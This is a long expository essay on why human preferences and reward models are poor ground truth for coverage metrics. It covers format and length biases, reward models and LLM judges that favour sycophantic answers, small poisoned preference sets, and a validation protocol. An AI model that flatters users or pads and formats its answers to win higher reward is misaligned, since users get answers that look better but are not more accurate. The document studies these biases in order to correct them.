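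But agreement is evidence only of reliability. If every rater followed the invented rule without noise, they would agree perfectly, and their verdicts would still depend more on presentation than on coverage. Real raters can also agree more on the less relevant question. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters agreed more when they judged summaries without the article (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35) than when they had it (0.22), although raters without the article can't check whether a summary captures it.

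Xiao and colleagues stress that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the score itself. A correlation of 0.6 with overall preference is good evidence that a metric predicts which texts people will like. That may be all a company needs if it wants to know which version of its chatbot users will choose. But the correlation is poor evidence that the metric measures coverage. To show that, the researcher would need human judgments of coverage.

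In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) doubt that a high correlation with overall quality is desirable, because quality is poorly defined. They cite a review of 165 papers in which researchers did not define the criterion for more than half of their 478 questions about quality, and used the word "fluency" for 15 different criteria. They argue for metrics with a narrower and better defined scope.

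Even when raters score each quality separately, their scores may not distinguish one quality from another. Xiao and colleagues check for this by testing whether different raters' scores for the same quality correlate more strongly than scores for different qualities, as they should, even when the latter come from one rater. They applied the test to ratings from *SummEval* (2020), in which three experts scored 1,700 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

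The experts largely agreed on coherence, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.81 between one expert's scores and another's. Their scores separated coherence from relevance less clearly. Coherence concerns how well a summary fits together and relevance concerns which content it includes, but each expert's own scores for the two had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high. The experts may have been rating one general impression under two names. The systems that wrote coherently may also have chosen their content well, which would produce a similar pattern even if the raters kept the two qualities distinct. One expert's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.74 with another expert's relevance scores, so a single rater's general impression can't be the whole explanation.

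A metric validated on such ratings can show the same overlap. G-Eval prompts a language model to score one quality at a time. When it used GPT-4 to score coherence, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance ratings. SummaQA, an older metric based on answering questions, responded only to consistency, which means agreement with the article. Xiao and colleagues consider SummaQA the more desirable metric for consistency, even though G-Eval's consistency scores had a slightly higher correlation with the experts' ratings.

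## Evaluators built from human preferences

Researchers test some evaluators against human judgments, but developers train others on them. A reward model learns from people's choices to score texts, and its scores help train the models that write answers. LLM judges are language models prompted to compare or score texts, and most have had similar training. Voters' preference for lists can therefore pass into an evaluator, and then into the text that new models write.

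### How a list earns reward

To build a reward model, developers usually replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, r. They show it pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one, and adjust it to minimise the average of this loss, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, also use:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

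This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a score for each text instead of a rating for each system. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other answer's, regardless of why people chose it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect no other difference between the answers would minimize its loss by giving the list a 65.5% chance of winning. To do this, it would add ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of every list, even one full of false statements.

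Real reward models detect much more than lists. If people preferred the answers with lists because those answers covered more facts, a model that could measure coverage would gain little accuracy by rewarding the lists themselves, but a list is far easier to detect than a missing fact.

Choosing answers by score can turn a moderate preference for lists into a consistent one. A bonus of 0.64 for a list corresponds to a 65.5% chance that it wins against an otherwise equal answer, but always choosing the higher score selects the list every time. Developers do this directly in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they train the model to write higher-scoring answers, which it can usually do more easily by adding a list than by adding a correct fact.

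Training with a reward model can also make answers longer without improving them much. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with an existing reward model. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, but answer quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

### The same answer with and without formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for format preferences in people, GPT-4 and reward models. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others, and more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 showed the same preferences on the AlpacaEval benchmark, usually more strongly, and the answers it chose averaged 325 words, compared with 239 for the others. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links,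 which people did not, although the paper's abstract attributes strong biases of this kind to human evaluators too.

These are raw counts from two different sets of answers, so they don't show how much of either preference was due to formatting. For a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues took answers that had a particular feature and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open models choose between the two versions. An evaluator with no format preference should choose the formatted version about half the time. Some of the results were:

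| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Evaluators differ in which formatting they favour. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, was neutral about lists but chose bold text almost every time. These win rates measure how consistently an evaluator prefers a feature, not how much the feature raises its score, because text with even a tiny bonus wins when everything else is equal.

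All of these models are now out of date. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo exaggerated a human preference, because no people judged the same pairs.

### Injecting a format bias

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately created a format bias. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and repeated the training with a few biased pairs added. In each added pair, the two answers differed only in format and the label favoured the formatted one.

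| Biased pairs added | List win rate | Bold win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the formatted examples were removed, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each differ only in format, and the model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the format. The cleaned data also contained no formatted answers that lost, so nothing in it countered this bias. The result shows how easily a model can learn a format bias under these conditions, but a dataset with many badly written lists might be harder to corrupt.

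Language models trained with the biased reward models also used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the language model's newest answers throughout training than when it scored one fixed batch at the start. Formatting increased even with the reward model trained without any formatted examples.

### Evaluators compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human choices on controlled pairs of answers. GPT-4o exaggerated one feature of an answer, then rewrote the result as an ordinary answer, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. The features were length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models and three LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

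The models' choices disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, while random choices would disagree about half the time. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority over 50% of the time. LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

The result for jargon suggests that reward models can exaggerate a mild tendency. In the Skywork sample, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. This corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 under the earlier formula, but the reward models chose answers with jargon much more often than people did.

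The 39.4% probably overstates the difference between models and people. A majority vote among three people is a noisy measure of what people prefer. Participants could also choose a tie, and the formula for disagreement counts a pair as a human preference for the ordinary version whenever there is no majority for the exaggerated one.

Lists were the exception, with reward models disagreeing with people on only about 15% of those pairs. Since the models chose the list in about 90% of pairs, people must have favoured it in roughly three-quarters or more. The comparison is close to the randomised formatting experiment that arena researchers have called for, and it suggests that people prefer lists for short factual questions. But GPT-4o changed some of the wording as well as the layout, and participants were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made them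 care more about layout than usual.

### One fact with and without a bullet

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, reduced the difference to a single mark. Three recent LLM judges saw the same correct answer twice, once in plain text and once with a Markdown bullet in front, and had to say which version was more faithful. Neither was, since the words were identical. The judges chose the version with the bullet at these rates:

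| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek favoured plain text for short answers and bullet points for long ones. GLM favoured bullet points at all lengths, though less strongly for long answers. A correction that assumes every judge favours Markdown would therefore make some judges worse.

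The two versions always appeared in the same order, so Gemini may have been choosing a position rather than plain text. The Turkish answers also differed in more than length, since the short ones were mostly fragments cut off by a software fault and a different model had written the long ones. Still, the judges had to assess faithfulness, not say which version they liked. Asking an LLM judge a narrower question evidently doesn't guarantee that it will ignore formatting.

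### Weaker and reversed biases

Reward models can rely less on style as they improve. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, using the site's votes as preferences. As the models and their training data grew, the models' choices tended to be less strongly linked to length or Markdown. The link was still stronger than in the human votes, so even the largest models relied too much on style.

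Their results suggest that the model first learned that people usually prefer longer answers, and only later learned what makes a shorter one better. Early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose.

Developers can also overcorrect for verbosity. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer of about 180 words with a right answer of about 170 or 480 words. An older model was more likely to choose the right answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, were less likely to choose the right answer when it was long, and sometimes preferred the short wrong one.

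All five models penalised uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with this hedge. This fits the earlier signs that training on preferences encourages an assertive tone.

Arena-StyleConflict, a benchmark by Liu, Miao and colleagues, uses 1,000 arena votes that went against the usual style preference. In every pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 32.8% of pairs on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

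This shows that people often choose the shorter, plainer answer and that reward models often fail to detect why. But a score below 50% doesn't prove that a model is more biased than voters in general, because the benchmark leaves out every pair in which voters chose the longer answer. If voters chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, for reasons no model could detect, a model would do best by always picking the longer answer. It would be right on 60% of all the pairs but on none of the 40 in the benchmark.

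### Removing a format bias

The simplest remedy is to delete formatted examples from the training data, but this removed 57% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs. They also tried splitting the reward into two parts whose sum is trained to predict people's choices. A penalty during training makes one part track the amount of formatting less and the other track it more.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, instead train a small classifier to predict a source of bias, such as which of two answers is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of the answers. The reward model learns to predict preferences while keeping as little information about that bias as possible in its representation. This can remove more complicated relationships than a penalty on a simple correlation can.

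The table shows how often the resulting models chose the formatted version, and their accuracy on two parts of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better:

| Method | Bold | List | Chat | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Delete formatted examples | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% |
| Two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% |
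| Classifier | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% |

All three methods nearly eliminated the format preference, but they affected accuracy differently. The classifier method improved accuracy on the harder questions and lowered it on the ordinary ones. The first three rows are the same in both papers, so Li and colleagues may not have retrained those models, and small differences between those rows and the last one mean little.

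The target of 50% assumes that formatting should never matter when the words are the same. If a list helps a reader find a fact, a reward model that gives the list no credit misses something useful. Bharadwaj and colleagues encountered this problem when they retrained reward models on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had already matched people's preference for lists, and retraining moved them away from it.

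### When one bias replaces another

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, though not format bias. It chose bold text less often than FsfairX did, but its preference for lists was 84%, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of shift is a general risk. Features such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with one another and partly with quality. If developers stop rewarding one, training can raise the score by increasing another.

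They demonstrated this by training a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty, running each version four times. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
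| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that a right answer is stated with more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

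One likely reason is that phrases such as "I'm not sure" add length and reward models already score them lower, so dropping them raises the score in two ways. This explains the confidence better than the lost accuracy. The shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A length penalty doesn't always reduce accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, a different penalty lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 61.4% for one model but raised it from 55.7% to 56.5% for another.

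Ordinary benchmarks can miss such a shift because they use a fixed set of answers, while training changes which answers a model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, the same corrected reward model helps one starting model and harms another, but all its benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

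They also re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. When all answers were pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four newest models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers.

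A better test is to train a model with the corrected reward, then measure the quality of its new answers along with several other biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that the correction hadn't simply replaced one bias with another. Twelve reported better results after using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, but they didn't report what happened to the other biases. Even the fuller test would miss any bias that researchers didn't think to measure.

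### Biases that voters share

Wang and colleagues' models got better at detecting deliberately inserted factual errors as model size and training data increased, but more training data did not improve their predictions of Chatbot Arena votes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were becoming more neutral about style while the voters were not. When they added length and formatting to the prediction as separate factors, much as arena style control does, the largest model predicted the votes better than a smaller one. More training data still didn't help, which they can't fully explain. The votes may be too noisy to predict much better.

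If their explanation is right, a less biased evaluator can look no better, or even worse, when researchers test it against votes. An evaluator that gives higher scores to text with lists, as voters do, can match more of their choices than one that ignores lists, just as a formatting metric can beat a perfect coverage metric. Removing this bias would then lower the evaluator's agreement with the votes, and its developer could easily conclude that the correction had made it worse.

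Researchers can still use votes to detect an evaluator that exaggerates people's biases, as they did for jargon and sycophancy, because its choices differ from people's. If the evaluator has exactly the same bias as the voters, comparing their choices won't reveal it, so researchers need evidence that doesn't come from overall preferences, starting with which facts each answer contains.

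## Better ground truths and their limits

Judgments about facts take more effort to collect than votes, and how researchers collect them affects what it means for a metric to agree with them. Each remedy below limits what human judges can respond to and loses something a plain vote would have recorded.

### Separate questions for separate qualities

The simplest change is to ask about coverage, accuracy and clarity separately. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 2026) collected both overall and separate judgments to check ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model scores long reports on computer science questions. Five experts read three reports on the same question and ranked them by overall preference. In another task, they marked irrelevant passages and checked whether the cited sources supported five to eight central claims. They also rated on a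 five-point scale whether the report covered everything they had expected.

The benchmark's overall score correlated with the experts' preferences at 0.25 for single reports, and at 0.40 or higher once the researchers averaged both by system. Experts agreed with one another only 55% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences are suitable for ranking whole systems, but that checking a single metric requires human judgments of the quality it measures. The benchmark's score is an average of four metrics, so researchers can't tell from a low correlation with preference which metric, if any, is at fault. Hwang and colleagues list 12 benchmarks that compare scores with human judgments, and only ScholarQA-CS2 has human judgments designed for each of its metrics.

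Judging each dimension separately can reveal a weakness that overall agreement hides. In *CompareDR*, the automatic evaluator matched 86% of the human reviewer's overall choices between research reports. It matched only 65% on responsiveness, the dimension that includes required coverage, and 59% on evidence. These figures are rough because they come from 80 pairs and one reviewer, but the overall figure alone would have made the evaluator seem better at judging coverage than it was.

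The drawback of separate scores is that somebody has to weight them to pick an overall winner. *CompareDR* gives responsiveness and evidence 30% each, and insight and readability 20% each. With those weights, ChatGPT Deep Research leads LongCat-DeepResearch by 83.1 to 82.6. Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat ahead by 83.3 to 83.2.

Raters may not judge qualities independently, even when asked about each one separately. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in outputs they disliked for other reasons, and the experts in SummEval barely distinguished coherence from relevance in their ratings. Giving each question to different people prevents one rater's general impression from affecting all the scores, but each rater's impression can still affect the score they give.

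### Listing the facts first

The experts who rated coverage for ScholarQA-CS2 compared each report with expectations they hadn't written down, and an impressive report could change those expectations. A written list of expectations would stay the same for both answers, but Pradeep and colleagues call writing one from scratch time-consuming.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a less labor-intensive version. Before opening either report, annotators note what the request asks for, including its sub-questions and scope. They read each report in full on its own, then review both side by side. The suggested time is 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers recheck any pair that took less than three minutes. The notes serve only as a reminder, since nobody scores the reports against them.

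Listing the facts first can also make assessors give omissions more weight in their overall preference than users would, as may have happened in the second TREC batch that Zendel and colleagues describe. This helps researchers measure coverage but misleads those who want to know which answer users will like.

Assessors can later add useful facts that the list left out, as long as they recheck every answer for each added fact. Otherwise, the answer that prompted the addition gets credit for the fact, but other answers that contain it do not.

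### The same layout for both texts

Researchers can remove differences in formatting before anyone reads the text, whereas style control estimates their effect after people have voted. In *DataSTORM*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared their own research system with OpenAI's Deep Research after removing the systems' names and giving both sets of reports the same presentation style. Ten evaluators with journalism experience judged reports on 20 topics, with two people per topic, and preferred DataSTORM's in 57.5% of comparisons.

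The shared style didn't make the reports equally easy to read. In 27.5% of comments, evaluators criticised DataSTORM's readability, accessibility or guidance on what to report next, and in 20% they praised its rival for useful background and a smooth introduction. A common layout removes differences in headings and lists, but not in sentence structure or the order of ideas.

Both ways of standardising a layout can change more than intended. Deleting the formatting keeps every word but worsens texts that depend on it. Without its bullets and line breaks, the Suez list from the beginning would read "Location: Egypt Joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea Length: about 193 km", which is worse than either original. Asking a language model to rewrite both texts in one style produces smoother prose but may drop or add facts, so somebody should check both rewrites against the key afterwards.

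Either method also removes any benefit that the original layout gave readers. Comparing standardised texts can show which system found better material, but a company choosing a system for its customers would be testing versions of the text that those customers will never see.

### Two sets of instructions about formatting

Guidelines for raters are easier to change than texts, but raters can be judging different things under two careful sets of guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) has annotators rank answers first by how well they follow instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Coverage is part of correctness, because an incomplete answer counts as less correct than a complete one. If two answers are equally correct, the better formatted one should win, and if they tie on everything, the shorter one should.

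In their guideline for judging research reports, Lv and colleagues tell annotators that headings, bold text and bullets "should not by themselves drive preference". Such formatting counts only if it makes the report more coherent or better suited to the request. When qualities conflict, annotators should put fit with the request first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. The guideline also states that a longer report or one with more citations isn't automatically better.

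The two Suez replies contain the same six facts, but the two guidelines could lead annotators to prefer different replies. Under the first, the list probably wins on formatting. If an annotator thought the two equally well formatted and clear, the list would still win because it is shorter, with 31 words to the paragraph's 41. Under the second, the bullets count only if they help the reply answer the question or make it more coherent, so an annotator could reasonably choose the paragraph. Neither guideline allows a tie, so a metric that correctly gives both replies 0.75 for coverage can't match either label.

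A third set of instructions, in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), goes further and tells annotators not to let formatting influence them at all. The annotators worked in spreadsheets, where bold text apparently appeared as words surrounded by asterisks. Asterisks are easier to ignore than well-designed formatting, so the instruction may work less well in a normal chat window.

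The first guideline reserves "slightly better" for pairs with no difference in correctness or in following instructions. About a third of the pairs received a slight preference after the researchers averaged the annotators' answers. If annotators did as they were told, most of those labels reflect presentation, length or personal taste, and there is no reason to expect a coverage metric to match them. One of the guideline's examples makes this distinction less clear, though. It gives a slight preference to an explanation of photosynthesis for its style and formatting, but adds that the answer also contains more facts.

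Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing between answers captures finer differences than rating them. These preferences may also reflect the instructions, which told annotators to settle such cases by formatting and length.

Researchers can easily test whether a warning about formatting works by including some pairs of texts with the same words, one plain and one formatted, and warning only half of the raters. If raters can call a tie, those who follow a strict instruction to ignore formatting should do so for these pairs. Any remaining preference for the formatted version among warned raters would show how far the warning failed.

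### Pairs with a known better answer

A test pair needs no preference label if its maker already knows which text is better. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to questions with verifiable answers, then tests whether an LLM judge picks the right one. RM-Bench, which tests reward models, also varies style. It includes short, detailed and heavily formatted versions of each right and wrong answer, so a plain right answer can be compared with a wrong one full of headings.

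Both benchmarks test accuracy, but a researcher can build pairs that test coverage in the same way. For example, the researcher could copy a reply that contains all eight facts in the Suez key, delete the opening date from the copy, and repeat that the canal is in Egypt to keep the length the same. The original is more complete regardless of which reply people prefer, and a judge can't identify it by its length.

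Such pairs contain only the faults somebody thought to insert. Deleting a sentence can leave an odd gap, whereas a system that never found a fact may write text that reads smoothly without it. A metric that scores well on deletions may therefore still fail to detect natural omissions.

Researchers can also reverse the test by keeping the facts and changing other parts of the text. For *CompareDR*, the model Codex Astra revised each of 40 reports three times, to make one version better, one worse and one no different in quality. The planned edits, which three reviewers had checked, were mainly to the analysis, synthesis, wording of claims and presentation, and were meant to keep the factual material and range of topics. If they did, a coverage metric should give each of the 120 revisions the same score as its original.

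The paper uses the revisions to test whether its evaluator detects changes in quality. It compares the full evaluator with a version (confusingly called "same-coverage") that uses the same criteria but scores each report alone. For readability, the full evaluator classified 21 of 25 cases correctly, and the version that scored reports alone classified 6. For evidence, they classified 8 and 9 of 18 cases correctly, respectively. Side-by-side comparison therefore helped most with readability, which a coverage judge should ignore.

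These results make both versions look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used the same revisions to choose the score difference that counts as a change and to run the test. They also don't report checking, fact by fact, that the edits preserved coverage. Anyone using the revisions to test a coverage metric should do that check first.

### Lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench

The best evidence for asking one overall question comes from JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues built to compare preferences with rubrics. The evaluators were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw three outputs, meant to be excellent, good and intermediate, and either scored them all against a rubric written by legal experts or chose between them in pairs.

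The researchers then ranked the three quality levels within each task, once by the lawyers' combined choices and once by their average rubric scores. The ranking from choices had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubric scores had a mean of only 0.150. A choice took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

The gap is much smaller for single judgments. A lawyer's choice matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling accounts for most of the difference between these figures and the correlations. If each vote independently had a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority of the roughly 17 votes on each pair of levels would match it about 93% of the time. If the lawyers shared a bias, pooling would make it look just as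 reliable.

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons why preferences might do better. People may find it easier to compare two texts than to score one alone. Experienced lawyers may also recognise qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as persuasive force or good strategic judgment, while a rubric covers only what its author foresaw. The second reason is a serious objection to replacing every verdict with a checklist, but it fits less well with the finding that preferences had their smallest advantage, five percentage points, among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience.

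### How the three levels differed

The meaning of the result depends on what made an output "excellent". The prompts for the three levels differed only in six settings: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, decisive judgment and nuance. All six rose or fell together. Every output also followed the same formatting guide, with numbered sections, descriptive headings and many tables, so the general layout was similar by design.

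The output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and in a typical task the excellent outputs were about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In all 30 tasks, average length followed the intended order exactly. Ranking by average word count would therefore have given a correlation of 1 with the intended order, higher than the lawyers achieved by either method.

In the follow-up experiment, the model rewrote the rival outputs to reverse the difference in length. If an excellent output had 1,500 words and its rival 750, the rewritten rival had about 2,250. The excellent outputs' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimate that it would be 57% at equal length, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points for the remaining advantage. Lawyers probably did respond to something besides length, but its effect may have been very small.

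Length may partly reflect better legal work, but how much the outputs differed in length hardly mattered in the original comparisons. Lawyers' preferences matched the intended order in 64% of the pairs with the smallest length differences and 66% of those with the largest. They may have noticed which output was longer without caring by how much.

The rubrics' poor result doesn't necessarily mean that they measure coverage badly. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on single rubric criteria, the two outputs received the same points. The output from the higher level got more points in 13% to 14% of comparisons and fewer in 10% to 12%. Most of the criteria the researchers examined in five of the rubrics concerned completeness. The lawyers may have missed real differences, or the "excellent" outputs may have included little extra content that the rubrics required. In the latter case, even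 a flawless coverage metric would have failed to recover the intended order.

GPT-5.4's scores for the same outputs support the second possibility. The points it awarded rose from an average of 9.4 for intermediate outputs to 10.3 for excellent ones, but deductions for faults such as errors and irrelevant material rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the average total fell from 7.5 to 7.3. By this scoring, the longer documents covered slightly more but contained more faults. Deductions affected the lawyers' own scores much less, so the additional faults can't fully explain the human result.

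JudgmentBench shows that experts' choices can be fast and, when pooled, very consistent in direction. It can't show that the choices measure completeness, because completeness always varied together with the other five qualities in the experts' comparisons. The researchers also tested mixed combinations of the six settings, and preferences again beat rubrics, by 58% to 45%, but GPT-5.4 was the only judge.

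### Clear presentation as part of quality

The main objection to removing presentation from an evaluation is that people read answers to use them. The journalists' complaints about DataSTORM illustrate this, because a report with a strong thesis still has to lead readers to it.

Raters who reward clear layout are often right about which answer is better. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers has good reason to ask for overall preferences between answers with their original formatting.

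A coverage metric is meant to show whether an answer left something out, and its users may act on the score by searching for more documents or adding a warning. If a tidy list raises the score, the score can hide an omission. A verdict that is right about quality can therefore lack construct validity as evidence about coverage.

The argument for readable text is a reason to measure readability, preferably with a separate score. A score that combines readability with factual coverage is useful for a final choice between systems, but when it falls, a developer needs to know whether the model omitted facts or made them hard to find, because the two problems need different fixes.

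A comprehension test can also measure the benefit of presentation, without asking readers which answer they prefer. Readers get two minutes with an answer, then respond to questions based on the key without looking back at it. Suppose a list and a paragraph each contain six of the eight Suez facts, but readers can report five of them after reading the list and three after reading the paragraph. Both answers have a coverage of 0.75, but readers learned 0.63 of the key from the list and 0.38 from the paragraph. A preference for the list would then be justified, because it informed readers better. If readers learned equally much from both, the preference would need another explanation, such as comfort or appearance.

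### A protocol for validating a coverage metric

Suppose a team wants to know which of two metrics, A and B, measures coverage better. The results below are invented, but the design uses the remedies above.

The team chooses 50 requests, and two assessors each write a key for every request, working independently from source documents before seeing any answers. This takes 250 hours at NIST's rate of two and a half hours per key, and would cost $7,750 at the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid their experts. The assessors then agree on a merged key for each request but keep the originals.

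Six systems answer every request, which gives 300 answers. They should include several of similar quality, because metrics look better than they are when the systems differ widely. The team then collects these human judgments and test pairs:

- **Coverage:** two people mark which facts in the merged key each answer contains, without knowing which system wrote it.
- **Accuracy:** other people check the answers' claims against sources, including claims that aren't in the key.
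- **Clarity and overall preference:** a third group sees the answers with their original formatting, rates how clear they are and chooses between pairs, with ties allowed.
- **Layout pairs:** 50 complete answers each appear in a plain and a formatted version with identical words.
- **Omission pairs:** each of those complete answers is paired with a copy that lacks one vital fact but has the same length. The complete version is plain and the incomplete one is formatted.

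The team fixes its rule for ties before looking at the results, using a separate set of requests. It also scores every answer by word count, as a baseline that any useful metric should beat. The results might be:

| Comparison | Metric A | Metric B | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with human coverage within a request | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Score lost when one vital fact is missing | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
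| Score gained from formatting alone | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Complete plain answer scores higher than incomplete formatted one | 88% | 40% | 50% |
| Agreement with overall preference, excluding ties | 57% | 66% | 61% |

If the team had collected only preferences, it would have chosen B. A does better in the first row, but a difference of 0.11 over 50 requests could be partly luck. The team should calculate a confidence interval for the difference by repeatedly resampling whole requests, since answers to the same request aren't independent.

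The next two rows show why the metrics differ. B's score falls by 0.04 for each missing fact and rises by 0.06 with formatting, so formatting makes up for one and a half missing facts. In A, the same formatting makes up for about a ninth of a missing fact. B therefore usually scores the incomplete answer higher when only that answer is formatted. The 88% and 40% in the fourth row are 44 and 20 of the 50 pairs, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

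The team should also report how well the two people who marked coverage agree with each other, because a correlation of 0.58 may look poor without a human comparison. If their scores correlate at 0.65 within a request, A is close to the level of a second person, but if they correlate at 0.9, A misses a good deal that people can see.

The report should also include the last row, plainly labeled. It shows that B better predicts what users will choose, which is useful to a product team but isn't evidence against A as a coverage metric. The accuracy judgments can be used to check whether A's scores also rise when answers add false claims on the right topics. If they do, A is measuring mentions of a subject rather than coverage of the facts in the key.

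Finally, the team should repeat the first comparison with each assessor's original key. If A beats B under both keys, the result doesn't depend on one person's idea of a complete answer. If A wins under one key and B under the other, more preference votes can't resolve the disagreement, and the assessors have to go back to the requests and decide which facts a good answer needs.
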